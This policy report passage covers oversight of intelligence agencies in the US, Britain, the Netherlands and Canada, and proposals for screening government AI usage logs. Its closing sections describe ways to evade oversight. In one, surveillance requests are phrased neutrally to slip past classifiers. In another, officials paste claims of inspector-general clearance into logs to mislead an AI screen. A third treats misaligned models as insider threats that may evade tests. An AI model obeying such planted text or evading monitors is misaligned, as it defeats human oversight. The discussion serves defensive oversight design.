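GAO stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough information. By around 1980 GAO had also become cautious itself, and in its *Requests for Intelligence Information* the Comptroller General told senior staff to take "particular care" with any work involving intelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress had made the intelligence committees the only channel for overseeing intelligence, leaving GAO no role. GAO never accepted this, and the text of Title 31 favours its reading. The statute bars lawsuits over intelligence records, which Congress would have had little reason to do if GAO had no right to ask for them.

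In 2010 the House tried to write GAO's access into the intelligence authorisation act, but the White House threatened a veto. Kel McClanahan, a national security lawyer who later urged Congress to give GAO a larger role, quotes Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, as complaining that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees". Congress compromised. Under the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, must issue a directive on GAO's access to them after consulting the Comptroller General.

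ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information*, took effect in June 2011. It opens with a policy of cooperating with GAO "to the fullest extent possible". Agencies may not refuse GAO categorically, or withhold information only because the intelligence budget paid for it. They must explain each refusal in writing and look for another way to meet the request.

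The exceptions cover most of what a reviewer of AI logs would want. Agencies generally may not give GAO information within the intelligence committees' purview for a review of "core" intelligence work, which includes collection, analysis, analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. They may never give GAO information on sources and methods or covert action. The head of each agency decides, and the directive provides no outside appeal.

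| What GAO might request from an intelligence agency | Likely answer under the directive |
|---|---|
| A finished intelligence report that an AI model helped to write | Generally yes, if the agency has already distributed it and it bears on the review |
| Training records and staffing for an AI program | Often yes, case by case |
| Logs of analysts' sessions with a model | Generally no, because they record analysis |
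| Logs from a covert influence campaign | No |

In 2014, GAO reported that eight civilian intelligence agencies and offices, including the CIA, kept unreliable inventories of their contract staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) describes a Senate hearing on that work as a sign of GAO's revived role in intelligence oversight. GAO could probably do a similar review of AI contracts today. It could establish what an agency bought and whether anyone tracked it, without learning what users typed.

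### The October 2026 study of Pentagon AI

GAO can examine far more at the Defense Department, where most of the work is not intelligence. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested GAO's latest study in its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its name for principles and practices meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo lists six tenets, and a 2022 plan divides the work into 64 tasks.

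GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Two of these are intelligence agencies, so the directive did not keep GAO out of such agencies altogether. The sample did not include the NSA.

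EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten respondents said no requirements for their project matched the Pentagon's tenets. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Nine components had created or started to create oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Six respondents had identified risks in using their system in operations, but that figure is hard to interpret because a team that found no risks may have looked less hard.

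The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help them, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets were in a memo and not a binding instruction, although the department had signalled that people should follow them.

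Two of the answers are relevant to classified use. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. If staff on a classified network cannot use the standard tools for assessing a model, they have to improvise or skip the assessment.

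GAO acknowledges that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. GAO noted in an earlier review of generative AI that the Pentagon is exempt from the AI inventories other departments must submit, so outsiders have no regular list to check the count against. The survey also predates the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements to put more companies' models on classified networks, since respondents answered between June and August 2025.

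GAO was asking officials about their plans, but it could answer several of the same questions better with a usage log. An official responsible for a target recognition tool can sincerely promise that staff will monitor its outputs. The log would show whether they did, provided the system also recorded who reviewed the outputs. It could also show how often operators rejected the model's suggestions and how long they spent on each. If a unit began using the tool for an unapproved purpose, the log might be the only record of it. A survey would miss it because the respondent may not know about it and has little reason to volunteer it.

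GAO would not have learned from any log that seven posts were empty, or that four projects had no requirements matching the tenets. Those gaps help explain why there might be nobody reading the logs.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed by email but had done neither by 22 October. It has also been slow to act on earlier advice. When GAO recommended a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce, officials partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO had heard nothing more by September 2025. GAO can repeat a recommendation every year and tell Congress that the department has ignored it, but it cannot order anyone to act.

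### The Privacy Board's mandate and access

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended a body to protect civil liberties while the government expanded its powers. Congress created the Privacy Board within the White House in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. The president nominates members for six-year terms and the Senate confirms them.

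The board reviews the executive branch's actions to protect the country from terrorism, and whether the government balances them with privacy and civil liberties. It has no general authority over intelligence, military operations or AI. It could review a model that sorts messages for signs of a terrorist plot, but not one that helps to plan an attack on a Chinese radar station. The board could examine only part of the invented case. It has reviewed Section 702 as a counterterrorism program since 2014, so it could reasonably ask about the searches of those messages. It could have asked for everything if the official had called the work counterterrorism, but the official called it counterintelligence, so the purchased location data and the profiles would be harder to get.

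Within its remit, the board may see all relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, and interview the agency's employees. It faces no exception for core intelligence work like the one that blocks GAO, but in late 2015 Congress barred it from information about covert action. If an employee unreasonably refuses a request, the board reports this to the head of the agency, who must ensure that the board gets the information. This is little help if the head is the one refusing, and the board cannot sue.

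The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cannot issue subpoenas itself. A majority of its members may ask the Attorney General to subpoena a private company or person. The Attorney General has 30 days to do so or explain in writing why not, and must report any refusal to the House and Senate judiciary committees. The board could use this procedure to seek logs from an AI company, but it would be asking a member of the president's cabinet to help investigate the president's agencies. The procedure does not apply to the agencies' own records.

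The board has used its access well at times. In January 2014, after studying classified case files, it reported that it had found no counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Three of the five members also concluded that the program had no sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. But the board took up the program only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it in 2013.

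### The removals of January 2025

The board needs a quorum of three members to take official decisions. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three members selected by Democrats to resign, and then dismissed them. They were Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair, Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist. One seat was already vacant, so the dismissals left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

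LeBlanc and Felten sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the FISA court and restricted the NSA's phone-records program. Walton described the board as independent and nonpartisan, and ruled on 21 May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. With both men back and Williams still serving, the board would have had a quorum.

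The statute does not explicitly require the president to have a reason for dismissing a member, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder. In 2007 Congress deleted a sentence under which members served at the president's pleasure, but did not add explicit protection from removal. Walton inferred that protection from the board's structure and purpose. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling during the appeal, and the full court declined on 18 July to reconsider the suspension (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). The appeals court then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

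That decision, issued in June 2026, gave presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The board's case was still open in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the D.C. Circuit to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered removals at two little-known boards, apparently including this one.

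LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that their board is different, because it investigates and advises but does not regulate or punish anyone. A court could accept that a president doesn't need full control over a body that exercises no executive power. After *Slaughter*, though, they seem unlikely to win, particularly because their statute doesn't mention removal.

### A report without a quorum

The board's staff published a review of Section 702 on 2 April 2026, when Williams was the board's only member. According to a footnote in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the board had approved the project in December 2024, while it still had a quorum, and two months before that had adopted a policy setting out what could continue without one. The members never voted on the report, which presents the analysis as the staff's own.

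The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and had robust privacy protections. They also found that the FBI mostly followed its search rules, although its searches on politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Congress and the agencies received a longer classified version.

The report was useful because it gave the public a detailed account of a secret program shortly before Congress had to vote on it. But it lacked the debate between members that had made earlier reports valuable. In 2023 the board split three to two over whether a judge should approve searches for Americans' communications, and both sides published their reasons. The three members who wanted a judge's approval are the ones Trump dismissed.

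The same route is unlikely to work for AI logs. The staff could finish the Section 702 review because a full board had started it, but they probably could not open a new investigation of frontier models on their own. The board did show interest in the subject before the removals, when it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024.

### Independence, staff and publication

A president would find it much harder to remove the head of GAO. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, which is partly why GAO can only make recommendations. The president chooses each new Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, and Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.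 Congress can also put pressure on GAO through its budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it by nearly half, though the final law did not make that cut.

The Privacy Board was fragile even before the removals. It had no members for several years after Congress made it independent, and it lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018. A president who wants to avoid its review can leave seats empty without dismissing anyone.

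GAO could also assign far more people to a large set of logs than the board could. It has about 3,500 employees, including a science and technology team, and GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) makes an "AI-ready workforce" one of its five priorities. The board has never had more than a few dozen staff, and it lost the only computer scientist among its members when Felten left. But its staff know the surveillance programs well, which helps a lot when a log refers to databases and legal authorities that an outsider would not recognise.

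Both bodies publish much more than the intelligence committees or the FISA court do, but neither can declassify what it finds. In February 2022 the CIA released redacted staff recommendations from the board's review of a program that collected data in bulk, including some about Americans. Most of the review stayed secret. The recommendations showed that a pop-up box reminded CIA analysts that they needed a foreign intelligence purpose to search for an American, but that they did not have to record that purpose.

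## Overseers abroad with direct access to agency systems

Most American overseers have to ask an agency to find a record and hand it over. Even Fox, whose office has a legal right to direct access, says the agencies control what the office can reach. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have each set up a permanent body outside the intelligence agencies with more direct access. The Dutch body comes closest to having direct access in practice.

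### The British commissioner

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson, oversees about 600 public authorities that use covert powers such as interception, hacking and informants. Judicial Commissioners in his office (IPCO), who are serving or retired senior judges, must approve most intelligence warrants after a minister has signed them. IPCO's inspectors later check how the agencies used their powers. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants that year, most of them for records of who contacted whom. It also carried out 393 inspections, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence.

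The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 obliges officials to give the commissioners the documents and help they need, including access to computer systems. In practice, the agencies still do much of the preparation for inspections. Before an inspection of MI5's informants, for example, MI5 compiles a complete list of them and gives it to IPCO's inspectors, who choose cases from it to read (IPCO, 2025).

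IPCO met its first outright refusal after inspecting the Foreign Office in November 2023. The inspectors had noticed that some applications to authorise activity abroad cited documents they had never seen. The Foreign Secretary refused to release them on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, saying they fell outside IPCO's remit. Leveson asked the new Foreign Secretary to reconsider and made a formal demand under the 2016 act. The documents arrived in September, ten months after the inspection. Leveson's legal power to demand them helped, as did the change of minister.

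An overseer's finding against an agency does not always change what the agency does. Leveson concluded that MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had wrongly disregarded a rule against inviting phone and internet companies to hand over customers' records voluntarily, but he accepted that following the rule strictly would be unworkable. The government removed the rule from the official code in June 2025.

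British law covers some data that American surveillance law leaves out. A British agency generally needs a judge's approval to keep and search a large set of personal data, even one it bought, if most of the people in it are of no interest to the agency. In the hypothetical case of the forty political opponents, IPCO could therefore ask about the purchased location data.

IPCO published its "scope of interest" in AI in March 2025, and inspectors now use it. It covers AI that helps officials apply for covert powers, carry out authorised surveillance, analyse the data they collect, or decide what to keep, share and delete. Ordinary commercial software with AI built in is included, so the scope would cover a frontier model used through a chat window. IPCO (2025) mainly wants to know whether AI lets agencies investigate more people or intrude further into their lives. A separate *AI Assessment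 Framework* suggests questions for judging whether using a model for a task is proportionate, but it is not IPCO policy.

So far this is a plan for asking questions, and IPCO has not published findings about particular classified models. It has also had to do more work on a smaller budget, which was £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% below the year before. It warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

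### What MI5 did not tell its inspectors

The worst failure of British inspection concerned an MI5 computer system that officials have described publicly only as a "technology environment". MI5 first approved it for use in 2010, and it came to hold a great deal of material collected under warrants. British law requires MI5 to limit the copying of such material and to destroy it once there is no good reason to keep it. A review in 2011 recommended compulsory training for users and a policy on deleting old data. The number of users then grew enormously, and the safeguards did not keep up.

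MI5 told IPCO about the problem only in early 2019, and inspectors made an urgent visit that March. In its inspection report of 29 March 2019, IPCO wrote that MI5 would "soon" start using an automated process to review and delete data in some of the systems. The published version is heavily redacted, and the findings on copying and on who had access are blacked out. MI5 started a compliance programme in July 2019, and IPCO returned several times to check progress, according to the *CIR independent verification report*.

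Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, wrote that judges had approved warrants without fully understanding the facts. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had broken the law between late 2014 and 2019 in how it kept data. It also found that the Home Office had not made adequate enquiries while ministers kept signing warrants.

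IPCO had existed only since 2017, but earlier commissioners had not been told either. Inspectors had a right to see the system, but this was little use because they had no reason to suspect a problem. They were probably concentrating on warrants and case files, which would not show whether a server was deleting old copies. Inspectors could miss a similar problem with a frontier model if they read a sample of sessions but never asked engineers where the application stores its data.

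The inspectors did better when they asked about equipment, though the agencies did the counting themselves. In 2023 IPCO told MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, and neither agency could find a considerable number of them. Some of the missing devices might have held Top Secret material, though most had encryption or a PIN.

### The informant known as Agent X

In a more recent case, the inspectors found the truth in MI5's files, but MI5 then persuaded them otherwise. In 2020 an MI5 officer told a BBC journalist that a violent neo-Nazi was an MI5 informant, hoping to stop a story about him. The man, known publicly as Agent X, had used his MI5 role to terrorise his girlfriend. MI5 then falsely told three courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are, which helped it withhold evidence from the woman, who was suing.

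IPCO's inspectors examined the file in 2022, after MI5 alerted them to the BBC's interest. They criticised MI5's record-keeping and concluded that it had disclosed the informant's role. When they sent MI5 a draft in February 2023 to check for factual errors, MI5 firmly denied the disclosure. Leveson asked for records from the time to support the denial. MI5 had none, but offered its assurances and the evidence it had prepared for the High Court.

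IPCO removed the finding. As the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* recounts, the final report of March 2024 stated that MI5 had planned not to reveal the man's role, the opposite of the truth. It also wrongly claimed that the journalist's witness statement confirmed there had been no disclosure. IPCO has since said that MI5 misled it, but accepted that the claim about the journalist's statement was IPCO's own interpretation.

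In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had misled the courts and the commissioner, according to *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (Starmer, 2025), a statement to Parliament by the then prime minister, who directed IPCO to investigate. Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led the investigation, and Leveson had to rely on an assurance from MI5's director general that the team could see legally privileged files. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the result as "serious and systemic failures". The officer who spoke to the journalist had known throughout what he had done, others at MI5 knew too, and the file contained evidence that should have prompted MI5 to look again.

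IPCO's defence is that the disclosure mattered less to its inspection than the missing records, and it did keep its criticism of those. IPCO may also have thought MI5 was unlikely to give the High Court false evidence. But an overseer with access to the raw file should not drop a finding based on it because the agency disagrees without documentary evidence. A usage log from an AI system would make such denials harder to sustain if reviewers trusted the log over the agency's explanation of it.

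The government promised to tighten oversight of MI5 after Goldring's report (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). On 3 November 2026, the High Court ruled that neither MI5 nor its staff would face contempt proceedings over the false evidence (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). The court held that such proceedings were not in the public interest (Green, *Spies and judges*, 2026).

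### Searching the Dutch services' systems

In the Netherlands, two bodies oversee both the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD). The TIB reviews requests to use intrusive powers, such as hacking and wiretapping, after a minister approves them and before the operation starts. If the TIB finds a request unlawful, the operation cannot go ahead. The services sent it 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025, according to the TIB. The CTIVD, a review committee, checks what the services do during and after an operation.

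The CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems at both services. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), staff often search those systems for policies, recorded communications and other documents, then interview employees to understand what they found. Employees must answer, under oath if necessary. The CTIVD can also enter the services' premises and hire outside experts.

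CTIVD's continuing investigation of how the services handle software flaws shows why direct access matters. When a service discovers a flaw unknown to the software's maker, it has to decide whether to report the flaw so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it for hacking. The default is to report. At least twice a year, CTIVD staff go into the services' systems and draw a sample of these decisions. If the services chose the sample, they could leave out the decisions that are hardest to defend. The same method would suit AI logs, because reviewers could pick sessions without revealing their choices beforehand.

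Another CTIVD inquiry resembles the invented case. A parliamentary committee asked the CTIVD whether the services had investigated people for criticising the government's coronavirus policy. In a report published in February 2026, the CTIVD found that the services had never investigated anyone for criticism alone. In every case it examined, they had grounds to suspect a danger, for example because the person's behaviour was aimed at violence or spreading hatred. This finding is more credible than an agency spokesman's assurance would be, because the CTIVD can open the files. An official who profiled political opponents and called it counterintelligence would have to expect the CTIVD to look for evidence supporting that claim.

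In 2025 the CTIVD also examined the AIVD's security vetting of two people suspected of leaking state secrets. It found that the AIVD had shared personal data orally with another government body and had not recorded this until four years later. Until then, a search of the AIVD's systems would have found no record of the exchange.

The CTIVD's ordinary conclusions are not binding. In late 2023 it told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies were unlawful because no statute properly covered them. The ministers disagreed and the partnerships continued. In February 2025 the CTIVD took the dispute to parliament, and the services later promised to write rules for the partnerships.

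A temporary law in force since July 2024 gave the CTIVD more power over investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. For some steps, such as scanning a computer system before hacking it, the head of the service can now give permission without the TIB's approval. In exchange, the CTIVD's supervision of those steps is binding, so it can order a service to stop and to destroy data. This lets the services act faster, but the CTIVD may find a bad operation only after it has begun. The government plans to replace the TIB and the CTIVD with a single body in a wider revision of the law.

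In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory inquiry into how both services use AI and automated data analysis. The inquiry grew out of its continuing study of their data and computer systems, for which it meets their chief information officers every quarter. The CTIVD wants an overview of the uses and their risks to citizens before it decides whether to review the lawfulness of particular uses. It therefore did not start by reading prompts, but it can read them without new legislation if the services keep them.

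### Canada's right of access and its limits

Canada created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) in July 2019 to review whether the government's security and intelligence work is lawful, reasonable and necessary. Unlike earlier review bodies, which each watched a single agency, NSIRA can follow an activity from one department to another. It has used this power to study how the country's two main intelligence organisations work together. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) relies mostly on human sources, and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) intercepts signals.

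In a January 2026 letter announcing its *Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Targeting Activities* (2026), NSIRA told the defence minister that the law gives it "full and timely access" to all information that departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material. The only exception is Cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' collective discussions.

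A legal right to information does not always give reviewers direct access to an agency's systems. NSIRA staff could search CSIS's databases themselves. In annual reports from the early 2020s, NSIRA complained that it lacked comparable access to CSE's systems, so it had to rely on CSE employees to find records and could not easily confirm that it had seen everything relevant. CSE has some reason for caution, because its systems hold secrets from allied agencies that may have set conditions on who sees them. That would justify vetting the reviewers and recording what they open, but it is a weaker reason for letting CSE run the searches.

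In December 2025 NSIRA listed a new review of AI in national security and intelligence work. The review will examine how the agencies define, use and oversee AI (Bronskill, 2026, *Canada’s spy watchdog to review security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence*). In 2024 a government advisory group urged the agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their AI systems. NSIRA can only recommend changes. A separate Intelligence Commissioner must approve certain CSIS and CSE activities before they begin, and issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year so far (rdnewsNOW, 2026).

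None of the three countries gives its review body authority over all military use of AI.

| Country | How reviewers reach records | Who can block an activity | Military coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Inspections, with a legal power to demand documents and access to systems | Judges at IPCO, by refusing a warrant | The Ministry of Defence's use of covert powers |
| Netherlands | Staff search the services' systems | The TIB beforehand; the CTIVD for some cyber operations | The military intelligence service |
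| Canada | A legal right to nearly all information, but uneven direct access | The Intelligence Commissioner, for certain activities | Defence intelligence and other national security work |

All three oversight systems would cover a model that helps analyse intercepted messages, but they would mostly not cover one that helps a commander choose targets in battle, unless the reviewers could treat part of its work as intelligence.

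### What the United States could copy

The Dutch practice of letting reviewers search for themselves is the easiest to copy. Congress would hardly need to change the wording of the law to give Fox's office this access. It could pay for secure terminals, require each agency to open accounts for the inspectors, and set a deadline. Because inspectors general belong to the executive branch, this would raise fewer constitutional problems than giving the same accounts to congressional staff. The law should also limit who can see the reviewers' searches, since the CIA used its monitoring of the network it shared with the Senate to trace what committee staff had read.

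Congress could also give a single body authority over civilian and military intelligence. If the NSA and Cyber Command shared a model, a body with the CTIVD's jurisdiction could trace a mistake from intelligence analysis into military planning, although it probably could not review the attack itself. Congress would find this harder to agree on than terminals for overseers, because the intelligence and armed services committees would each want the new body to report to them.

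Advance approval by judges would be more difficult. IPCO's Judicial Commissioners work in an oversight office rather than a court, so they can combine approving warrants with ordering inspections and advising on policy. The US Constitution would make it hard to give the FISA court the same range of duties. Congress could create a board of retired judges within the executive branch, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A British government generally needs a vote in both houses of Parliament to remove a Judicial Commissioner.

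The larger difference is in who controls secrets. The British Parliament can require ministers by law to show documents to a commissioner, and ministers cannot claim that the constitution lets them ignore that law. American presidents do make such claims about classified information, and could make them against an outside reviewer whatever the statute said. Dutch and British ministers also need parliament's support to stay in office, so a critical report has some force even when it isn't binding. The CTIVD was presumably relying on this when it took its dispute over the cyber partnerships to parliament.

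That dependence can also work against oversight. A government with a parliamentary majority can usually change a rule its overseer has just enforced, as Britain did with its code on company records. The prime minister also decides, after consulting IPCO, whether any of its annual report must stay secret. In the United States, the president's opponents can control Congress, as they will from January 2027, and subpoena a report the president would prefer to withhold.

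## Proposals for reviewing AI logs, and what review could catch

Dutch reviewers can check how their intelligence services handle software flaws by reading a sample of decisions. But a large American agency whose analysts use a frontier model every day could produce millions of sessions a month, far more than any overseer could read. Some recent proposals would have software screen the logs first. Others would test the models or require Congress to approve the riskiest uses in advance.

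### Comprehensive logs with automatic flags

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes the broadest logging plan. Congress would require agencies to log their AI use comprehensively and would designate the logs as federal records. It would also need to set a retention period, because agencies can delete short-lived federal records quickly. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the FISA court.

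Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. Investigators can indeed reread a logged session word for word, which they can't do with an unrecorded conversation. But in the hypothetical case of the forty political opponents, the AI does nothing unusual when it answers an authorised user's request. To catch such cases, a review system would have to flag suspicious requests as well as unusual AI behaviour.

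The proposal acknowledges that some safeguards could slow the government's adoption of AI and leave it weaker against foreign competitors. Flags raised after a session ends should cause little delay. A bigger problem is that presidents would probably resist them, because they would automatically send classified material outside the executive branch before officials could object. Sending the flags to an inspector general first would avoid that dispute but make the review somewhat less independent.

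Two bills from Senator Adam Schiff would create parts of such a system. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend, prioritise or attack targets. These systems would have to record target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for someone to review an attack afterwards. The bill would let cleared Pentagon staff audit the systems, so the review could stay entirely inside the department.

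Schiff's other bill, described in Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026), would require law enforcement agencies to report how they use AI on raw information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The report would cover the agencies' use as a whole, so it would probably not include any one official's session.

### A month of five million sessions

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency logs 5 million sessions in a month, 50 of them abusive, and reviewers read 2,000 chosen at random. Such a sample would contain an average of 0.02 abusive sessions (2,000 × 50 ÷ 5,000,000), so the chance that it includes even one is about 2%. If the abuse continued at the same rate for a year and the reviewers drew a new sample every month, their chance of seeing any of it would still be only about one in five. To have an even chance in a single month, they would have to read about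 69,000 sessions.

Random samples are much better for measuring common problems than for finding a single case of abuse, such as one analyst reading a girlfriend's email. If 1% of sessions broke a rule, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 such sessions, and reviewers could estimate the true rate to within about half a percentage point. Sampling worked for Judge Bates in 2011 because he wanted to know how often a collection system picked up Americans' messages.

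Suppose an AI screens every session, catching 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would find 45 of the 50 abusive sessions, but it would also flag about 5,000 of the nearly 5 million innocent ones.

| Method | Sessions that people read | Hours, at ten minutes each | Abusive sessions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,000 | About 330 | 0.02 |
| AI screen, then people | About 5,045 | About 840 | 45 |
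| People read everything | 5,000,000 | About 833,000 | 50 |

The 840 hours would be full-time work for five or six people, which one large agency could afford. But the figure depends heavily on the share of innocent sessions that the screen flags. Reading the flags would take about 8,300 hours if that share were 1%, and about 90 hours if it were 0.01%.

The table's figures also depend on readers recognising abuse whenever they see it. More than 99% of the flags would be false alarms, and a tired reader could easily dismiss a real one. But abuse tends to cluster. If one official ran all 50 sessions, a reader who recognised one could pull up the rest from the same account.

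Reviewers could not learn from the logs alone that the screen catches 90% of abuses. The five abusive sessions it missed would be among nearly 5 million it passed, and a random sample of 2,000 of those would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. A better test is to plant realistic fake abuses in the system, without telling the people who run the screen, and count how many it flags.

A screen can flag only sessions that were logged. Suppose 20 of the 50 abusive sessions took place in a tool that, like the FBI's filter function, kept no log. The same screen would then find 27 on average. Even a perfect screen would find only 30, and its operators could truthfully report that it had caught every abusive session in the log. The real loss would probably be worse than if 20 sessions had gone unlogged at random, because anyone planning abuse has a reason to look for a tool without a log.

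Reviewers can sometimes detect gaps in application logs by comparing them with the model host's own count of requests. If the host counted 300,000 more requests than the applications had logged, reviewers would know that records were missing but not what those requests contained.

### Who writes the screening rules

Someone has to define abuse before software can look for it. If the agency writes the rules alone, it could exempt everything labelled counterintelligence, and the software would not flag the forty profiles. The agency might have an innocent reason for the exemption, since counterintelligence officers routinely investigate individuals and would otherwise trigger constant alerts.

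Senator Gillibrand's military AI bill in the U.S. Senate would regulate the Pentagon using a definition that covers any "dossier, watchlist, score, profile, targeting package, or other record" organised mainly around an identifiable person. A screen could use the same definition to flag every session in which a model produces such a record about an American, regardless of the official's label. This would also flag routine background checks on job applicants, so reviewers would have to narrow the rule, for example to sessions that profile several people with the same political connection and cite no open case.

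Rules that look for suspicious words would be easy to avoid. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that a surveillance request phrased neutrally, as a data analysis or code generation task, may not trigger classifiers trained on overtly harmful language. For example, an official could ask the model to "standardise these forty records and fill in missing fields", which sounds like office work. The paper proposes that people read a subset of the responses. Screening would work better if it examined what the model retrieved and produced.

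Some disputes about which AI uses to flag are disputes about the law. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. An agency that considers this use lawful would not write a rule to flag it, and its own auditors might agree. An outside body should therefore be able to add rules and keep some of them secret from the people whose sessions it screens.

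For Section 702 data, the FISA court could approve the screening rules along with the search rules, but it would need to know which AI systems were reading the data. Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702* suggests asking whether the court has received a comprehensive description of these systems.

### Whether overseers can trust the reviewing AI

An AI reviewer may miss the same things as the model it reviews, especially if one company built both. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits on the auditor's impartiality, on whether the auditor's tools share a technical basis with the audited system, and on the quality of the evidence. An audit would get a zero if the testers use the same model family as the audited system and the operator can rewrite the logs.

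Using two models from different suppliers would reduce this risk but give reviewers more work. If each model missed 10% of abuse and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice, their mistakes would be partly related, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Reviewers reading every session that either model flagged would also face about 10,000 false flags a month and nearly 1,700 hours of work.

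The logs contain text written by the people under review, who could use it to mislead the reviewer. For example, an official could paste in a sentence stating that the inspector general had already cleared the work, and a poorly built AI screen might accept the claim. Engineers can make this harder by having the screen treat everything in a log as evidence and never as an instruction, but current models don't always do this.

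A reviewing AI would also see more secrets than almost any employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that national security agencies should treat AI models as possible insider threats, test them in the setting where they will work, and add controls that limit the damage if a model evades the tests. Sensible controls would let a reviewing AI read sessions and raise flags, but not delete anything or contact anyone except the people who read the flags. Agencies already have to monitor user activity on classified networks to catch human insider threats, so they have some of the tools and practices this would require.

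People would still have to check whether the screening software works, and experience in financial auditing is not encouraging. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a review in which Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. An inspector general would be making the same mistake by buying a screening tool and never planting a test session to see whether the tool flags it.

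### An evaluator under Congress

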